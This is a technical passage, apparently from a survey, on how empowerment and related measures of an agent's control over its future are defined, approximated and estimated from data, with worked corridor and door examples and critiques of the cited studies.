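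The differences disappear only if the agent can undo everything it does. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) measures how irreversible a change is by the time and energy needed to undo it, so smashing a glass jar is more irreversible than taking off its lid. If we turn cell 5 of the corridor into a pit that the agent can't climb out of, then with a horizon of four steps or more, cells 1 to 4 all have 2.32 bits and the pit has 0. A long horizon therefore suits a researcher who is mainly worried about irreversible mistakes, while a shorter one is better for comparing places that the agent can move between freely.

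Researchers have sometimes chosen the horizon that produced the behaviour they wanted. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) reports that the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect was determined informally for each experiment. This is a fair way to show that empowerment *can* produce some behaviour, but it is weak evidence that empowerment predicts the behaviour, because a different horizon might have predicted something else. The horizon also changes the effect of the noise that researchers add to keep capacity finite. Over a few steps, the noise may hide the differences between possible results, while over many steps the results may be so far apart that the noise hardly matters. Reporting the measure at several horizons would show how much it depends on this choice.

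### Discounting later steps

A researcher can give later steps less weight instead of ignoring everything after a fixed step. Turner and colleagues complain that a fixed horizon doesn't account for the agent's discount rate, which POWER includes.

Schneider and colleagues add up the empowerment at each horizon, with a weight that shrinks as the horizon grows:

Eλ(s) = E₁(s) + λ E₂(s) + λ² E₃(s) + …

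Here λ is greater than 0 and at most 1, and the sum stops at some total length. In the corridor, with λ = ½ and horizons of one to four steps, cell 1 scores 2.58, cell 2 scores 3.46 and cell 3 scores 3.62. The scores differ even though all the cells have the same four-step empowerment. But the total is not the capacity of any one channel, so a score of 3.62 doesn't mean that the agent can reliably choose among 2^3.62 results. Schneider and colleagues say that their method avoids having to find the right horizon for each environment, but it still requires choosing λ.

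In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) keep a single channel but look at the agent's state at a random moment. At each step, the trajectory continues with probability γ and otherwise stops. The measure is the capacity of the channel from the agent's plan to its state when the trajectory stops.

An agent that knows the code needs two steps to get into a room, and the chance that the future lasts that long is γ². If the future stops earlier, the agent is still outside and its choice of room is lost. This is another erasure channel, and its capacity is 5γ² bits for the two values of γ used here. The capacity is 1.25 bits with γ = 0.5, where the future lasts one step on average, and 4.51 bits with γ = 0.95, where it lasts 19. Discounting avoids a sudden jump when a room comes within reach, but the choice of γ still matters about as much as the choice of a horizon.

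### Plans that react to what happens

The usual assumption is *open-loop* control, in which the agent commits to all its actions in advance. Under *closed-loop* control, the agent can adjust each action to what it has seen so far.

Suppose someone has left a note with the code in a drawer beside the door. The agent has three steps, enough to read the note, type the code and pick a room. Under open-loop control the note is useless, because the agent must decide what to type before reading it. Its best plan is to type two different codes and then pick a room, which gives 0.10 bits. Under closed-loop control, it can follow the plan "read the note, type whatever it says, go to room 7", and there is a similar plan for every other room and for staying outside, so the capacity is 5.04 bits.

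Salge and colleagues expected that feedback would make the calculation much harder and usually make little difference. That may be true of mazes the agent already knows, but it is unlikely to be true where the agent has to find something out before it can act.

Ji and colleagues deal with feedback by making the whole plan the channel's input. They call each plan a *skill*, a rule that sets the agent's action in each state. Another approach keeps the individual actions as the input, but ordinary mutual information doesn't distinguish the actions' effect on the observations from the observations' effect on the actions. Suppose a lamp turns on or off at random at every step, and an agent presses one of two disconnected buttons, "on" or "off", to match the lamp's previous state. Over ten steps, the mutual information between the presses and the lamp's states is 9 bits, because every press after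 the first reveals the lamp's previous state, even though the agent has no control over the lamp.

*Directed information*, which Massey introduced in 1990, separates the two directions. From actions A to observations O over n steps, it is

I(A₁:ₙ → O₁:ₙ) = Σ I(A₁:ᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁:ᵢ₋₁)

At each step i, the formula measures how much the actions so far reveal about the new observation beyond what the earlier observations revealed. For the agent that copies the lamp, this is zero at every step. Directed information in the opposite direction, from the lamp to the agent, is 9 bits. The two values always add up to the ordinary mutual information. Capdepuy defined closed-loop empowerment as the largest directed information that any policy can achieve.

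Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, extend this to any two stretches of time. Directed information requires both sequences to start at the beginning and have the same length. Their *generalized directed information* can measure, for example, how much the actions in steps 3 to 5 affect the observations in steps 8 to 10:

I(Aₐ:ᵦ → O꜀:ₔ) = Σ I(Aₐ:ₘᵢₙ₍ᵦ,ᵢ₎ ; Oᵢ | A₁:ₐ₋₁, O₁:ᵢ₋₁), for i from the later of a and c up to d

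where the actions run from step a to step b, and the observations from step c to step d. The formula treats everything that happened earlier as known. Otherwise an early action that determined both a later action and a later observation could make it look as though the later action had caused the observation.

In the corridor, Abel and colleagues' version of empowerment differs from the original even when the agent must commit to its actions in advance. With two steps from the middle cell, the original gives 2.32 bits because it uses only the last observation. Their version uses directed information, which covers both observations, so it distinguishes nine paths and gives 3.17 bits. Abel and colleagues say that their version reduces to the original under this condition, but the formulas as written don't support that here.

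### Influencing and being influenced

Abel and colleagues use the same quantity to define *plasticity*, which is how much an agent's observations influence its actions. An agent that always does the same thing has zero plasticity. Because the definitions treat the agent and the environment symmetrically, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. In their example, two poker players observe each other's actions. A player with more chips has more possible bets, and so more ways to influence the other.

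They also prove that an agent can't maximize both empowerment and plasticity at once. The two add up to a mutual information, which can't exceed what either the actions or the observations could carry. Ten on-or-off button presses can carry at most 10 bits. An agent that sets a working lamp at random at every step uses all 10 bits to influence the lamp, so it has none left to respond to anything.

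One illustration is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room, a coin toss decides whether the light is on, and the lever does nothing. The mouse's control over the light grows from room to room until it is complete in the last. The mouse can learn the most about the coin in the first room, where it has no control, and nothing about the coin in the last.

The theorem compares influence in both directions between the same two stretches of time, so it doesn't imply a general conflict between learning and control. As Abel and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can be influenced first and have influence later. In the door example, the agent learns the code in the first step and uses it in the next two, so learning gives it more control.

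Abel and colleagues also point out that plasticity is always zero in a deterministic environment, because the observations could not have been different. If the door's code is always 37 and the note always says so, an agent that learns the code by reading the note still has zero plasticity. They suggest that versions based on the agent's memory or internal state might fix this.

### Where the agent ends

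These calculations require a line between the agent and its environment, but the formulas don't determine where it goes. In Abel and colleagues' definitions, swapping the actions and observations turns any agent into an environment, and vice versa. A researcher has to decide whether the agent includes only a body, or also its tools and the people who work for it.

Suppose the code is on a card in the agent's wallet. If the wallet is part of the agent, then the agent knows the code and has 5.04 bits at a horizon of two steps. If the wallet is part of the environment, the agent needs a step to look at the card and has only 0.05 bits at the same horizon. Moving the boundary can therefore have the same effect as extending the horizon by one step and allowing feedback.

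Hired help raises another problem. Suppose an agent that doesn't know the code can call a locksmith, who succeeds at every job he accepts but refuses half of all customers for lack of paperwork. If the locksmith is part of the environment, the refusals affect the probability of each result, and the capacity is 2.5 bits. If the locksmith is part of the agent, the free choice assumption covers his actions too, so the calculation ignores the refusals and gives 5.04 bits. Assuming that a hand will do whatever the agent wants is reasonable, but assuming the same of another person is much less so.

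Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that no fixed boundary is right for a physical agent. Its sensors, its limbs and the process that chooses its actions are parts of the world, and the world can damage or change them. An injured hand reduces the number of actions available to the agent, so the available actions depend on the state. They propose that an agent's model of itself could expand to include other agents whose behaviour is reliable and coordinated with its own.

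That may be a good account of how animals treat their companions, though Christov-Moore and colleagues offer it as an argument and a research plan, not an experimental result. A moving boundary also makes measurement awkward. If a system gains reliable control over a helper and we then redraw the boundary to include the helper, the system looks like a larger agent instead of one that has gained power over somebody. A researcher tracking whether an AI system is gaining power would do better to fix the boundary at the start and treat any later helpers as part of the environment.

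### How other agents respond

Other people's responses can change what an agent can reach even if the boundary stays fixed. Suppose an agent knows the code, but a guard inside can bolt the door. The agent's capacity is 5.04 bits if the guard never bolts it, 2.5 bits if the guard bolts it at random half the time, and 0 if the guard bolts it whenever the agent approaches. A researcher who had seen the guard let other visitors in might calculate 5.04 bits for an agent that the guard would never let in.

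Salge and colleagues summarise work by Capdepuy on agents that share a world and each try to maximise their own empowerment. In some worlds, one agent can gain empowerment only if another loses it. In others, selfish behaviour leaves everyone with high empowerment. In a third kind, the agents settle into strategies like the equilibria of game theory, where each agent's choice depends on what the others do. In one simulation, the agents could sense only how many others were nearby in each direction. An isolated agent had nothing to sense and a crowded one couldn't move, so the agents evolved to form structures that gave them both others to sense and some room to move.

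Adding up the empowerment of agents that share a world is also a mistake. Suppose two people stand at opposite ends of a staircase, each with a switch that toggles the same lamp. Each has 1 bit of control if the other does nothing, but together they still have only 1 bit, because the lamp has only two states. If one of them flips their switch at random, the other has 0 bits. Anyone who publishes a figure for one agent therefore needs to state what they assume the others are doing. Oberman's guarantee, for example, explicitly assumes the worst about an adviser.

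Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that agents who depend on each other can reach more futures by cooperating, so an agent that cares about its options far into the future has a reason to protect other agents' options too. They accept that agents may restrict one another when one can gain only at another's expense, but argue that doing so often fails in the long run. The argument depends on the agents continuing to need each other, so it gives an agent that could replace its helpers much less reason to look after them.

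### Capacity under a cost limit

An agent's budget can limit which policies it is able to follow, as when a robot has little memory or computing power. Abel and colleagues represent such limits by taking the maximum over a smaller set of policies, which can lower empowerment but never raise it. Alternatively, every policy can remain available at a price. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* puts the price in joules and defines empowerment under an energy limit E₀ as

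E(E₀) = max I(A; O), over all ways of choosing actions whose average cost is at most E₀

It proposes *empowerment per joule*, which is this capacity divided by E₀.

Suppose an agent knows the code, entering a room takes 10 joules, and staying outside takes none. If the agent enters on a fraction q of its visits, it uses an average of 10q joules per visit, and its mutual information is at most h(q) + 5q bits, where h(q) is the entropy of a choice between entering and staying outside with probabilities q and 1 − q.

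| Average energy allowed | Fraction of visits on which it enters | Capacity | Bits per joule | Bits per joule with 1 joule of idle energy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 J | 0.01 | 0.13 bits | 1.31 | 0.12 |
| 1 J | 0.10 | 0.97 bits | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 5 J | 0.50 | 3.50 bits | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 9.7 J | 0.97 | 5.04 bits | 0.52 | 0.47 |

In the fourth column, the agent looks more efficient the less it does, and the ratio grows without limit as the energy approaches zero. This is because staying outside uses no energy but still gives an observer information. The paper warns about this kind of "free control". If we also count 1 joule per visit for being switched on, as in the last column, the ratio peaks at about 0.60 bits per joule, when the agent enters on roughly a third of its visits. The paper recommends reporting the whole curve of capacity against energy, because a single ratio depends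 heavily on how we count idle energy.

A published figure also needs several other conventions:

- Which energy counts. The default is everything the agent needs in order to act, including sensing, communication and the computer that chooses its actions. A figure that covers only the motors shouldn't stand for the whole agent.
- What "doing nothing" means, and how much energy it uses.
- How finely the observations are divided, or how much noise they contain.
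- The horizon, and whether someone resets the world between trials.
- How long the trial takes, since working very slowly can save energy.
- How the researcher estimated the capacity.

The paper mentions a physical yardstick of about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature, far beyond any current hardware. In practice, the measure is for comparing machines under the same conventions. The paper's one worked example compares two language models by how much their text prediction improves per joule of training, which is a measure of learning. The paper includes no measured value of empowerment per joule, so it doesn't show how well the conventions would work for a real robot.

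## How a bounded agent approximates its own accessible future

An agent with three actions has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible action sequences over 20 steps. The corridor and the door are small enough for exact calculations, but most worlds aren't. A *bounded agent*, meaning one with limited computation, memory, time and knowledge of its world, has to estimate its accessible future, and most of the shortcuts lose some accuracy.

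In the corridor, different action sequences keep leading to the same five cells, so the agent can list the cells it could be in after each step without recording how it got there. Extending the list takes at most 15 checks per step, or 300 over 20 steps. This method gives the exact empowerment as long as every action has one result and there aren't too many states. It stops helping when the agent can rearrange its surroundings, because the number of states becomes too large. A cube seven cells across, where any cell may or may not hold a block, has about 10¹⁰³ possible arrangements.

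### Sampling random paths

The agent can instead try some of the sequences at random. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) uses this method for a simulated agent that digs and builds in a world of blocks. The agent has 12 actions and looks 15 steps ahead, so there are about 15 quadrillion possible sequences. The program simulates a random sample of them and counts how many different sensor readings they lead to.

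If the simulation is correct and deterministic, the agent can reach every future the program finds, so the count can be too low but not too high. The count also can't exceed the number of samples. With 1,000 samples, the estimate is at most log2 1,000, or about 9.97 bits, no matter how many futures the agent can reach.

Causal path entropy also requires the probability of each path. Wissner-Gross and Freer's formula for the force leads to a sampling procedure with three steps. The agent simulates N random walks from its present state, estimates how likely each walk was, and averages the first kicks, with more weight on the unlikely walks:

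F ≈ (2Tc / Tr) × (1/N) Σ fᵢ(0) × [−ln Pr(xᵢ)]

Here fᵢ(0) is the first kick of walk i and Pr(xᵢ) is the probability of that walk.

Suppose the agent is in cell 2 of the corridor, and we run each of the nine two-step sequences once, using bits for the weights. The three that begin by going right follow different paths, each with a chance of 1/9 and a weight of 3.17, for a total of 9.51. Of the three that begin by going left, two follow the same path because of the wall. That path has a chance of 2/9, so those two sequences each have a weight of 2.17, and the total for the left is 2.17 + 2.17 + 3.17, or 7.51. The average push is (9.51 − 7.51) / 9, or 0.22, to the right.

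The difference between the sides is small compared with the weights, so an agent that samples walks at random can easily get the direction wrong. It needs about 440 walks to choose correctly 98% of the time, even though only nine sequences exist. If it first subtracts the average weight from every walk's weight, it needs only about nine walks.

A programmer called dyth tried to reproduce Wissner-Gross and Freer's particle in a box in a GitHub repository named *causal-entropic-forces*. The program runs random walks (200 in the sample settings), estimates how densely their end points are packed, and uses that estimate to move the particle. Dyth warns that the code can't reproduce the experiment reliably. Unlike Wissner-Gross and Freer's particle, dyth's doesn't go to the centre, and dyth isn't sure why. One possible cause is the direction of movement. Dyth describes moving the particle towards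 the most likely end point, but the force should push it away from crowded outcomes. *Notes On Entropic Forcing*, an online description of a similar procedure, has a minus sign at this step.

One faulty hobby program is weak evidence against the letter. However, both procedures estimate a different quantity from the letter's, because they use the density of end points rather than the density of whole paths. Kappen's objection applies only to whole paths, so a program of this kind might balance a pole without supporting the letter's formula.

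### Narrow passages

Random sampling works worst when only a few sequences lead to a large part of the world. With three actions, there are 59,049 sequences of ten steps. An agent that tries 1,000 of them at random has a chance of

1 − (1 − 1/59,049)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1.7%

of finding one particular sequence. To have a 95% chance, it would need about 177,000 tries, three times the number of sequences, because random sampling repeats itself.

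Suppose the agent is in a room with 20 cells, next to a hall with 1,000, and the door to the hall opens only if the agent's first ten moves are exactly right. If the horizon is long enough to reach every cell, empowerment is log2 1,020, or 9.99 bits. But 98% of the time none of the 1,000 samples reaches the hall, so the estimate is at most log2 20, or 4.32 bits. If one sample does reach the hall, it adds only one cell, which raises the estimate to at most 4.39 bits.

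In *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) tested a similar case in the world of blocks. Their agent stood on a small platform surrounded by lava, and a narrow bridge led to a much larger area. Crossing the bridge took four exact moves. With 12 actions and a horizon of ten steps, there were about 62 billion possible sequences, but the agent could simulate at most 10,000 steps before each decision.

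When the agent sampled random walks to choose its action, it started towards the bridge in only 2 of 100 runs. If one of its 12 actions led that way, an agent choosing blindly would have taken it about 8 times in 100, so sampling seems to have been worse than guessing. This is probably because most random walks from a narrow bridge soon end in the lava, which makes the bridge seem to offer few options.

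### Searching where new futures keep turning up

Salge and colleagues' remedy is to simulate more sequences that begin with promising actions. Their program grows a tree of action sequences from the present state, and each branch keeps a set of the different end states found through it. The program chooses which branch to extend by the score

(end states found / visits) + 0.01 × √(log(total visits) / visits)

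The first part of a branch's score is high while the branch keeps producing new end states, and the second part rises the longer the program goes without visiting the branch. A branch with 8 end states from 10 visits scores about 0.8 on the first part, and one with 40 from 100 visits scores 0.4, so the program would extend the branch with 10 visits. When time runs out, the agent takes the action whose branch has the most end states in total.

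They also tried three additions. One gives a bonus for end states that no neighbouring branch has found, which favours going through a doorway over wandering around a room. Another counts the states along the way as well as the final one. The third tries all possible last actions instead of one.

For 1,000 random worlds and a horizon of four steps, Salge and colleagues compared the results with an exact search of 22,621 simulated steps. On the smallest budgets, random sampling and the plain tree search picked the best action only about a quarter of the time, the same as blind guessing. They had tried just one sequence for each first action, so every action seemed to lead to exactly one future. The additions helped, and a program with all of them headed for the bridge in 52% of runs. However, Salge and colleagues acknowledge that counting the states along the way changes the quantity, so their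 most successful program no longer estimates ordinary empowerment.

### Fractal AI

Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester, in *Fractal AI*, also move the search towards neglected regions, but without storing a tree. Their method, which they based on causal entropic forces, uses a swarm of simulated copies of the agent, called walkers:

1. Every walker starts in a copy of the present state, takes a random first action and keeps a record of it.
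2. At each step, the program measures the distance between each walker and another one chosen at random. It multiplies this distance by the reward at the walker's position to get a "virtual reward", after putting both quantities on a common scale.
3. The program compares each walker's virtual reward, V, with that of a second random walker, W. If W is larger, the first walker jumps to the second one's state with probability (W − V) / V, or 1 if this is more than 1. It also takes over the second walker's recorded first action.
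4. Walkers that haven't jumped take another random action.
5. At the horizon, the share of walkers with each recorded first action gives the agent's chance of taking that action.

In one illustration, three walkers begin with action A and three with action B. After some jumps, only one walker still carries A, so the agent takes B with probability 5/6.

This can get a swarm through a narrow passage. A walker that makes the first few moves correctly is soon far from the others, so some of them jump to its position and try the next move from there. Suppose 100 walkers face the ten exact moves, and those that fall behind always copy the leaders. About a third will guess each move correctly, so the swarm gets through in ten steps, or 1,000 simulated moves. Independent random walks would need about 590,000 moves on average. But this works only if partial progress is visible. On a keypad that gives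 no sign until the last digit, a walker that has typed the right first digit looks the same as one that has typed a wrong one.

Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester say that if the program ignores all differences in reward except the one between being alive and dead, the method is nearly equivalent to maximising empowerment. This is true only in some worlds, because walkers also drift apart when the simulation contains chance events, and the program doesn't subtract variety that the agent didn't cause. The shares of walkers also don't measure how open the future is, since a share of 5/6 for action B could result from 10 reachable futures or 10 million.

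They tested the method on 50 Atari video games. This version used the games' scores as rewards, so the results are evidence more about the search than about seeking open futures. They report that it beat a professional game tester in 49 games, the human world record in 32, the best learning programs in 45 and the best earlier planning programs in all 50. They also report that, on average, it simulated 359 times fewer steps per action than the earlier planners, which used at least 150,000.

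The claim about all 50 games is too strong, because their table shows ties in four (Boxing, Double Dunk, Pong and Tennis) and a lower score in Wizard of Wor, 99,900 against 161,640. They explain that a bug limits scores in that game to 99,999, which suggests that the earlier planner ran under different conditions. They also used two versions of the method. One makes a new plan before each move, while the other searches through the game from the start until some path reaches a target score, then replays the best path. The table doesn't show which version produced each score.

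Both versions need a simulator that can be copied and reset. For Atari, Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester used copies of the game itself. They accept that this makes the comparison with learning programs unfair, since those have to learn from experience. A robot can't copy its physical surroundings in this way. Nobody seems to have independently tested the Atari results, although the code is public.

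The definition of distance also affects performance. In eight games, the program scored 61% higher on average when it compared the game's memory instead of screen images. A single changed bit of memory can fill the screen with fireworks, which makes two similar situations look far apart. In another experiment, a simulated rocket performed best when the distance used only its position and velocity.

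### Keeping a few useful sequences

In 2011, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv proposed *impoverished empowerment*, a version of Klyubin and colleagues' measure that takes less computation. The agent examines every short sequence of actions, keeps the few that add most to its empowerment, and continues from their end points with another set of short sequences. If several sequences lead to the same state, it keeps only one.

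An agent with three actions, for example, could divide 20 steps into four blocks of five and keep ten sequences after each block. It would examine 243 sequences in the first block and 2,430 in each of the others, for a total of 7,533 instead of 3.5 billion. Anthony and colleagues argued that this method is also closer to what a real mind could do.

The agent may discard a sequence before its value becomes clear. If the first block leads to 50 different states, each adds equally to the count, so the agent can't use the count to choose which ten to keep. If only one of the 50 is next to the exit, the agent has a 1-in-5 chance of keeping it. Adding a little noise to the calculation helps because the agent then favours end points that are far apart, but it could still discard the one next to the exit if another end point is close by.

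*General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, by Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, developed the idea in studies based on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and Pac-Man. It added *strategic affinity*, which groups action sequences into strategies by how much their possible futures overlap. In the corridor, an agent that moves from cell 3 to cell 2 can be in cells 1, 2 or 3 after one more step, while one that moves to cell 4 can be in cells 3, 4 or 5. The two moves share only cell 3, so they would count as different strategies. An agent that keeps one sequence from each strategy is less likely to keep ten versions of the same plan.

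They combined this with a prediction of later empowerment, so the player could choose a set of action sequences in an unfamiliar game without knowing its goal. *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, a thesis on this work, demonstrates the choice of actions in the prey game based on Pac-Man and uses the box-pushing game to show that the chosen actions are strategically diverse.

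These games suit the method well. A player who pushes a box into a corner in Sokoban can't get it out, and a player who is caught in Pac-Man can do nothing more, so positions with few options are mostly bad. Salge and colleagues argue that designers often build games this way.

### Counting legal moves

Game programmers have long used mobility, the count of legal moves, as a stand-in that takes much less computation. If each move leads to a different position, the logarithm of this count is the player's empowerment one move ahead, before the opponent replies. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a chess game, which gives an empowerment of 4.32 bits.

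In his 1950 paper on programming a computer to play chess, Shannon gave an example of a rule for scoring positions that included mobility, with each extra legal move worth a tenth of a pawn. Around the same time, the psychiatrist Eliot Slater counted the legal moves in master games and found that the eventual winners tended to have more of them, with the gap growing as the games went on. This doesn't show that mobility causes wins, because a losing player has usually lost pieces and so has fewer moves available.

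Counting legal moves can also mislead. If White opens by moving the king's pawn one square, White will usually have 30 legal moves next turn. Moving the queen's pawn two squares usually leaves 28, yet strong players generally prefer that opening. Reducing the opponent's mobility is a good aim until it reaches zero, when the game is drawn unless the opponent is in check. In positions known as *zugzwang*, every legal move makes the player's position worse, so the player would rather pass.

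Mobility is useful in Othello because a player who runs out of safe moves may have to give up a corner, which the opponent can then hold for the rest of the game. But simply counting legal moves gives a move that hands over a corner the same value as a safe one. The count is also a poor guide at the end of the game, when only the number of discs matters and having one winning move is better than having five losing ones.

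### Errors in the agent's model

In most of these experiments, the program had a correct simulation of its world. Salge and colleagues' program knew all the rules of the world of blocks, including things the agent couldn't sense. A real agent has to learn how its world works, and its mistakes can make its accessible future look larger or smaller than it is.

Suppose an agent in the corridor doesn't know about the wall beyond cell 5. In cell 5, it thinks it can reach cells 3 to 7 in two steps, so it estimates 2.32 bits when the true value is 1.58. Another agent thinks the door with 32 rooms behind it is part of the wall. It estimates 0 bits, while someone with the code would have 5.04.

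Mistakes about chance can also make an agent's estimate too low or too high. An agent that thinks a reliable lock opens only half the time estimates 0.32 bits of control instead of 1. Suppose a lamp turns on or off at random, and an agent tries each of two disconnected buttons once. Half the time, the lamp will be on after one button and off after the other. If the agent then concludes that the buttons control the lamp, it estimates 1 bit when the true value is 0. Small errors also build up over time. A model that predicts each step correctly 95% of the time gets all of a 20-step path right only 36% of the time, if the errors are independent.

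An agent that seeks open futures is especially vulnerable to overestimates. Suppose it compares ten places that all have a true empowerment of 3 bits, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 bit too high or 1 bit too low. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the agent will go to an overestimated place, expecting 4 bits.

An agent that wrongly believes it can reach cell 5 may discover the mistake when it walks there and bumps into a wall, and it can then correct its model. An agent that mistakes a door for a wall has no reason to go there, so its mistake may last much longer. We should therefore expect an experienced agent's errors to be mostly about options it doesn't know it has.

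### People in a crafting game

The best evidence that people use estimates of this kind comes from a computer game. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*, who made about 4.7 million attempts over three weeks. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to create up to 720 others. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work, about one in 75. The players received no reward for playing. On average, they made 158 attempts and found 51 elements.

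Brändle and colleagues define the empowerment of an element as the number of different elements it can directly help create. "Human" leads to 83 others, while "alien" leads only to "UFO". Like mobility, this is a count of options one step ahead, not a channel capacity.

Players can't see this count, so Brändle and colleagues built a stand-in for their intuitions. They trained two neural networks on the meanings of the elements' names and on parts of the game's list of valid combinations. One network estimated whether a combination would work, and the other estimated what it would produce. The value of a combination was

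chance that it works × Σ (chance of each result × number of elements that result leads to)

A player who thinks life and clay have a 50% chance of producing a human would value combining them at 41.5. A player who is certain that life and space produce an alien would value combining those at 1.

The researchers then compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried. Empowerment predicted the choices better (coefficient 0.38) than a preference for elements the player hadn't used much (0.22). Players were also more likely to use a new element straight away if it led to many others, and to keep playing if they had recently found such elements.

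Other explanations account for some of this. Players strongly preferred elements they had used recently (coefficient 1.76), partly because the game left unsuccessful elements on the screen. Players may also have just wanted their next attempt to work, which could look like a preference for empowerment because a combination that fails has none. To test this, Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failures only with other failures. Empowerment, now calculated from the game's true list, still predicted the choices, but its coefficient was only 0.08. The study therefore supports a modest effect of empowerment alongside a simpler wish to succeed. Players may also have been pursuing goals of their own, such as making a solar cell, a possibility that Brändle and colleagues raise but didn't test.

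Their second experiment is more informative about approximation. They made two smaller games with the same 345 discoverable elements and rules for combining them. *Tiny Alchemy* had ordinary names and pictures, while *Tiny Pixels* had invented names and scrambled pictures.

| | *Tiny Alchemy* | *Tiny Pixels* |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 97 | 98 |
| Average attempts | 466 | 159 |
| Average elements found | 89 | 28 |
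| Coefficient for empowerment | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Coefficient for little-used elements | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Both groups could have reached the same elements through the same combinations. Empowerment helped predict choices only when players could use what they already knew about fire, clay and water to guess which elements would be useful. The researchers paid both groups for finding new elements, so this comparison doesn't show what unpaid players would do in a game without familiar meanings.

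### The agent's future or its ignorance

If a researcher samples an agent's options in a correct simulation without chance events, the agent can reach at least as many futures as the sample finds. A low count may reflect only the researcher's limited search, so comparisons between places are unreliable, as the bridge example shows.

If the agent acts on its own estimate, the error affects what it does. An agent that doesn't find the bridge stays on the platform. This failure differs from low subjective empowerment, which is defined for an agent that works out everything that follows from its beliefs. An agent can be right about the result of every move and still never find the four-move sequence that crosses the bridge.

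It may even be sensible for the agent not to look. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, describe an agent that weighs the value of a better choice against the cost of finding it. The agent starts with default probabilities P₀ and pays a price α for each bit by which it departs from them. Its best policy is

P(x) ∝ P₀(x) × 2^(U(x)/α)

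where U(x) is the value of option x. Suppose the agent faces 1,000 door codes, is equally likely to try any of them by default, and pays a price of 1 per bit. If opening the door is worth 5, the best policy enters the right code only 3% of the time. At a value of 10 this rises to 51%, and at 15 to 97%. The formula doesn't measure actual computing time, however. Settling on one code costs log2 1,000, or about 10 bits, whether the agent reads it on a note or tries every code in turn.

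A researcher can check whether ignorance lowered an agent's estimate by telling the agent the ten moves to the exit and repeating the measurement. If the estimate rises by several bits, the first one was low mostly because the agent didn't know the route, since the room and the hall haven't changed. Giving the agent more computation is a weaker check, because the estimate can stay the same even when the agent is missing the exit. In the room beside the hall, the agent would still miss it 84% of the time with 10,000 samples.

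## Estimating control from recorded behaviour

An agent that samples futures in a correct, deterministic simulator may undercount the futures it can reach, but cannot overcount them. An analyst without a simulator has to work from records of what the agent did in each state and what happened next. Estimates from these records are often too high.

### Counting outcomes

The simplest method is to count how often each outcome followed each action, treat the frequencies as probabilities, and use them to calculate mutual information. When the agent that tried each of two disconnected buttons once used this method, it estimated 1 bit of control over the lamp half the time, so its average estimate was 0.5 bits when the true value was 0. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* explains that mutual information can't be negative, so if the true value is zero, chance differences in the counts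 can only raise the estimate.

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) derives the size of the error. A small sample tends to look less varied than its source, so for a quantity with K possible values and N samples, the estimated entropy is too low by about (K − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits. Mutual information is the entropy of the actions plus the entropy of the states, minus the entropy of the two together. With A actions and S states there are A × S combinations, so the last entropy is the most understated, and subtracting it leaves an estimate that is too high by

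[(AS − 1) − (A − 1) − (S − 1)] / (2N ln 2) = (A − 1)(S − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

With 10 actions, 100 states and 1,000 samples, the formula gives 0.64 bits of control for an agent that has none. Reducing this to 0.01 bits would take about 64,000 samples, or about 1.7 million if the actions are the 243 possible five-step sequences built from three moves.

An analyst can subtract the expected error from the estimate, but *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) warns that the formula for this error holds only when every possible response occurs many times. In the example, each combination occurs once on average. If all the actions and states are equally likely and unrelated, the average estimate is about 0.75 bits, so subtracting 0.64 still leaves 0.11 bits even though the true control is zero.

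*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compared four corrections on data from neural networks. One of them, subtracting the formula's value, changed the estimates by only 0.11 bits on average when there were plenty of samples for the number of patterns. When there were too few, it lowered them by 3.7 bits on average and made some negative. The true value can't be negative, so an analyst who sees a negative estimate can at least tell that something is wrong. The other three corrections failed without any such sign.

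The formula can also make an estimate less accurate. In the middle of the corridor, each of the nine two-step sequences has only one possible result. If the agent picks sequences at random for 100 trials, counting gives about 2.17 bits on average, slightly below the true 2.20. The formula still subtracts 0.23 bits, because it assumes that every sequence can lead to every cell, and this lowers the estimate to about 1.94.

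Shuffling is another way to judge the error. The analyst pairs the recorded actions and outcomes at random, which breaks any real connection between them, and repeats the calculation. *History biases reveal novel dissociations between perceptual and metacognitive decision-making*, a study of human choices, did this 1,000 times for each participant and took the 95th percentile of the results as the threshold for a real effect. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, a study of brain responses, subtracted the shuffled values instead, and reports that this slightly understates the information when the true value is high. In the corridor, shuffling creates combinations that the walls and moves rule out, so it exaggerates the error.

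Guaranteed error bars are much wider. For 1,000 samples of 10 actions and 100 states, the worst-case formula in *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives error bars wider than the whole possible range of 0 to 3.32 bits, so they rule out no value. An analyst would need about 2.6 million samples to be 95% sure of an error below half a bit. These formulas also assume independent trials, but consecutive steps in one long recording aren't independent.

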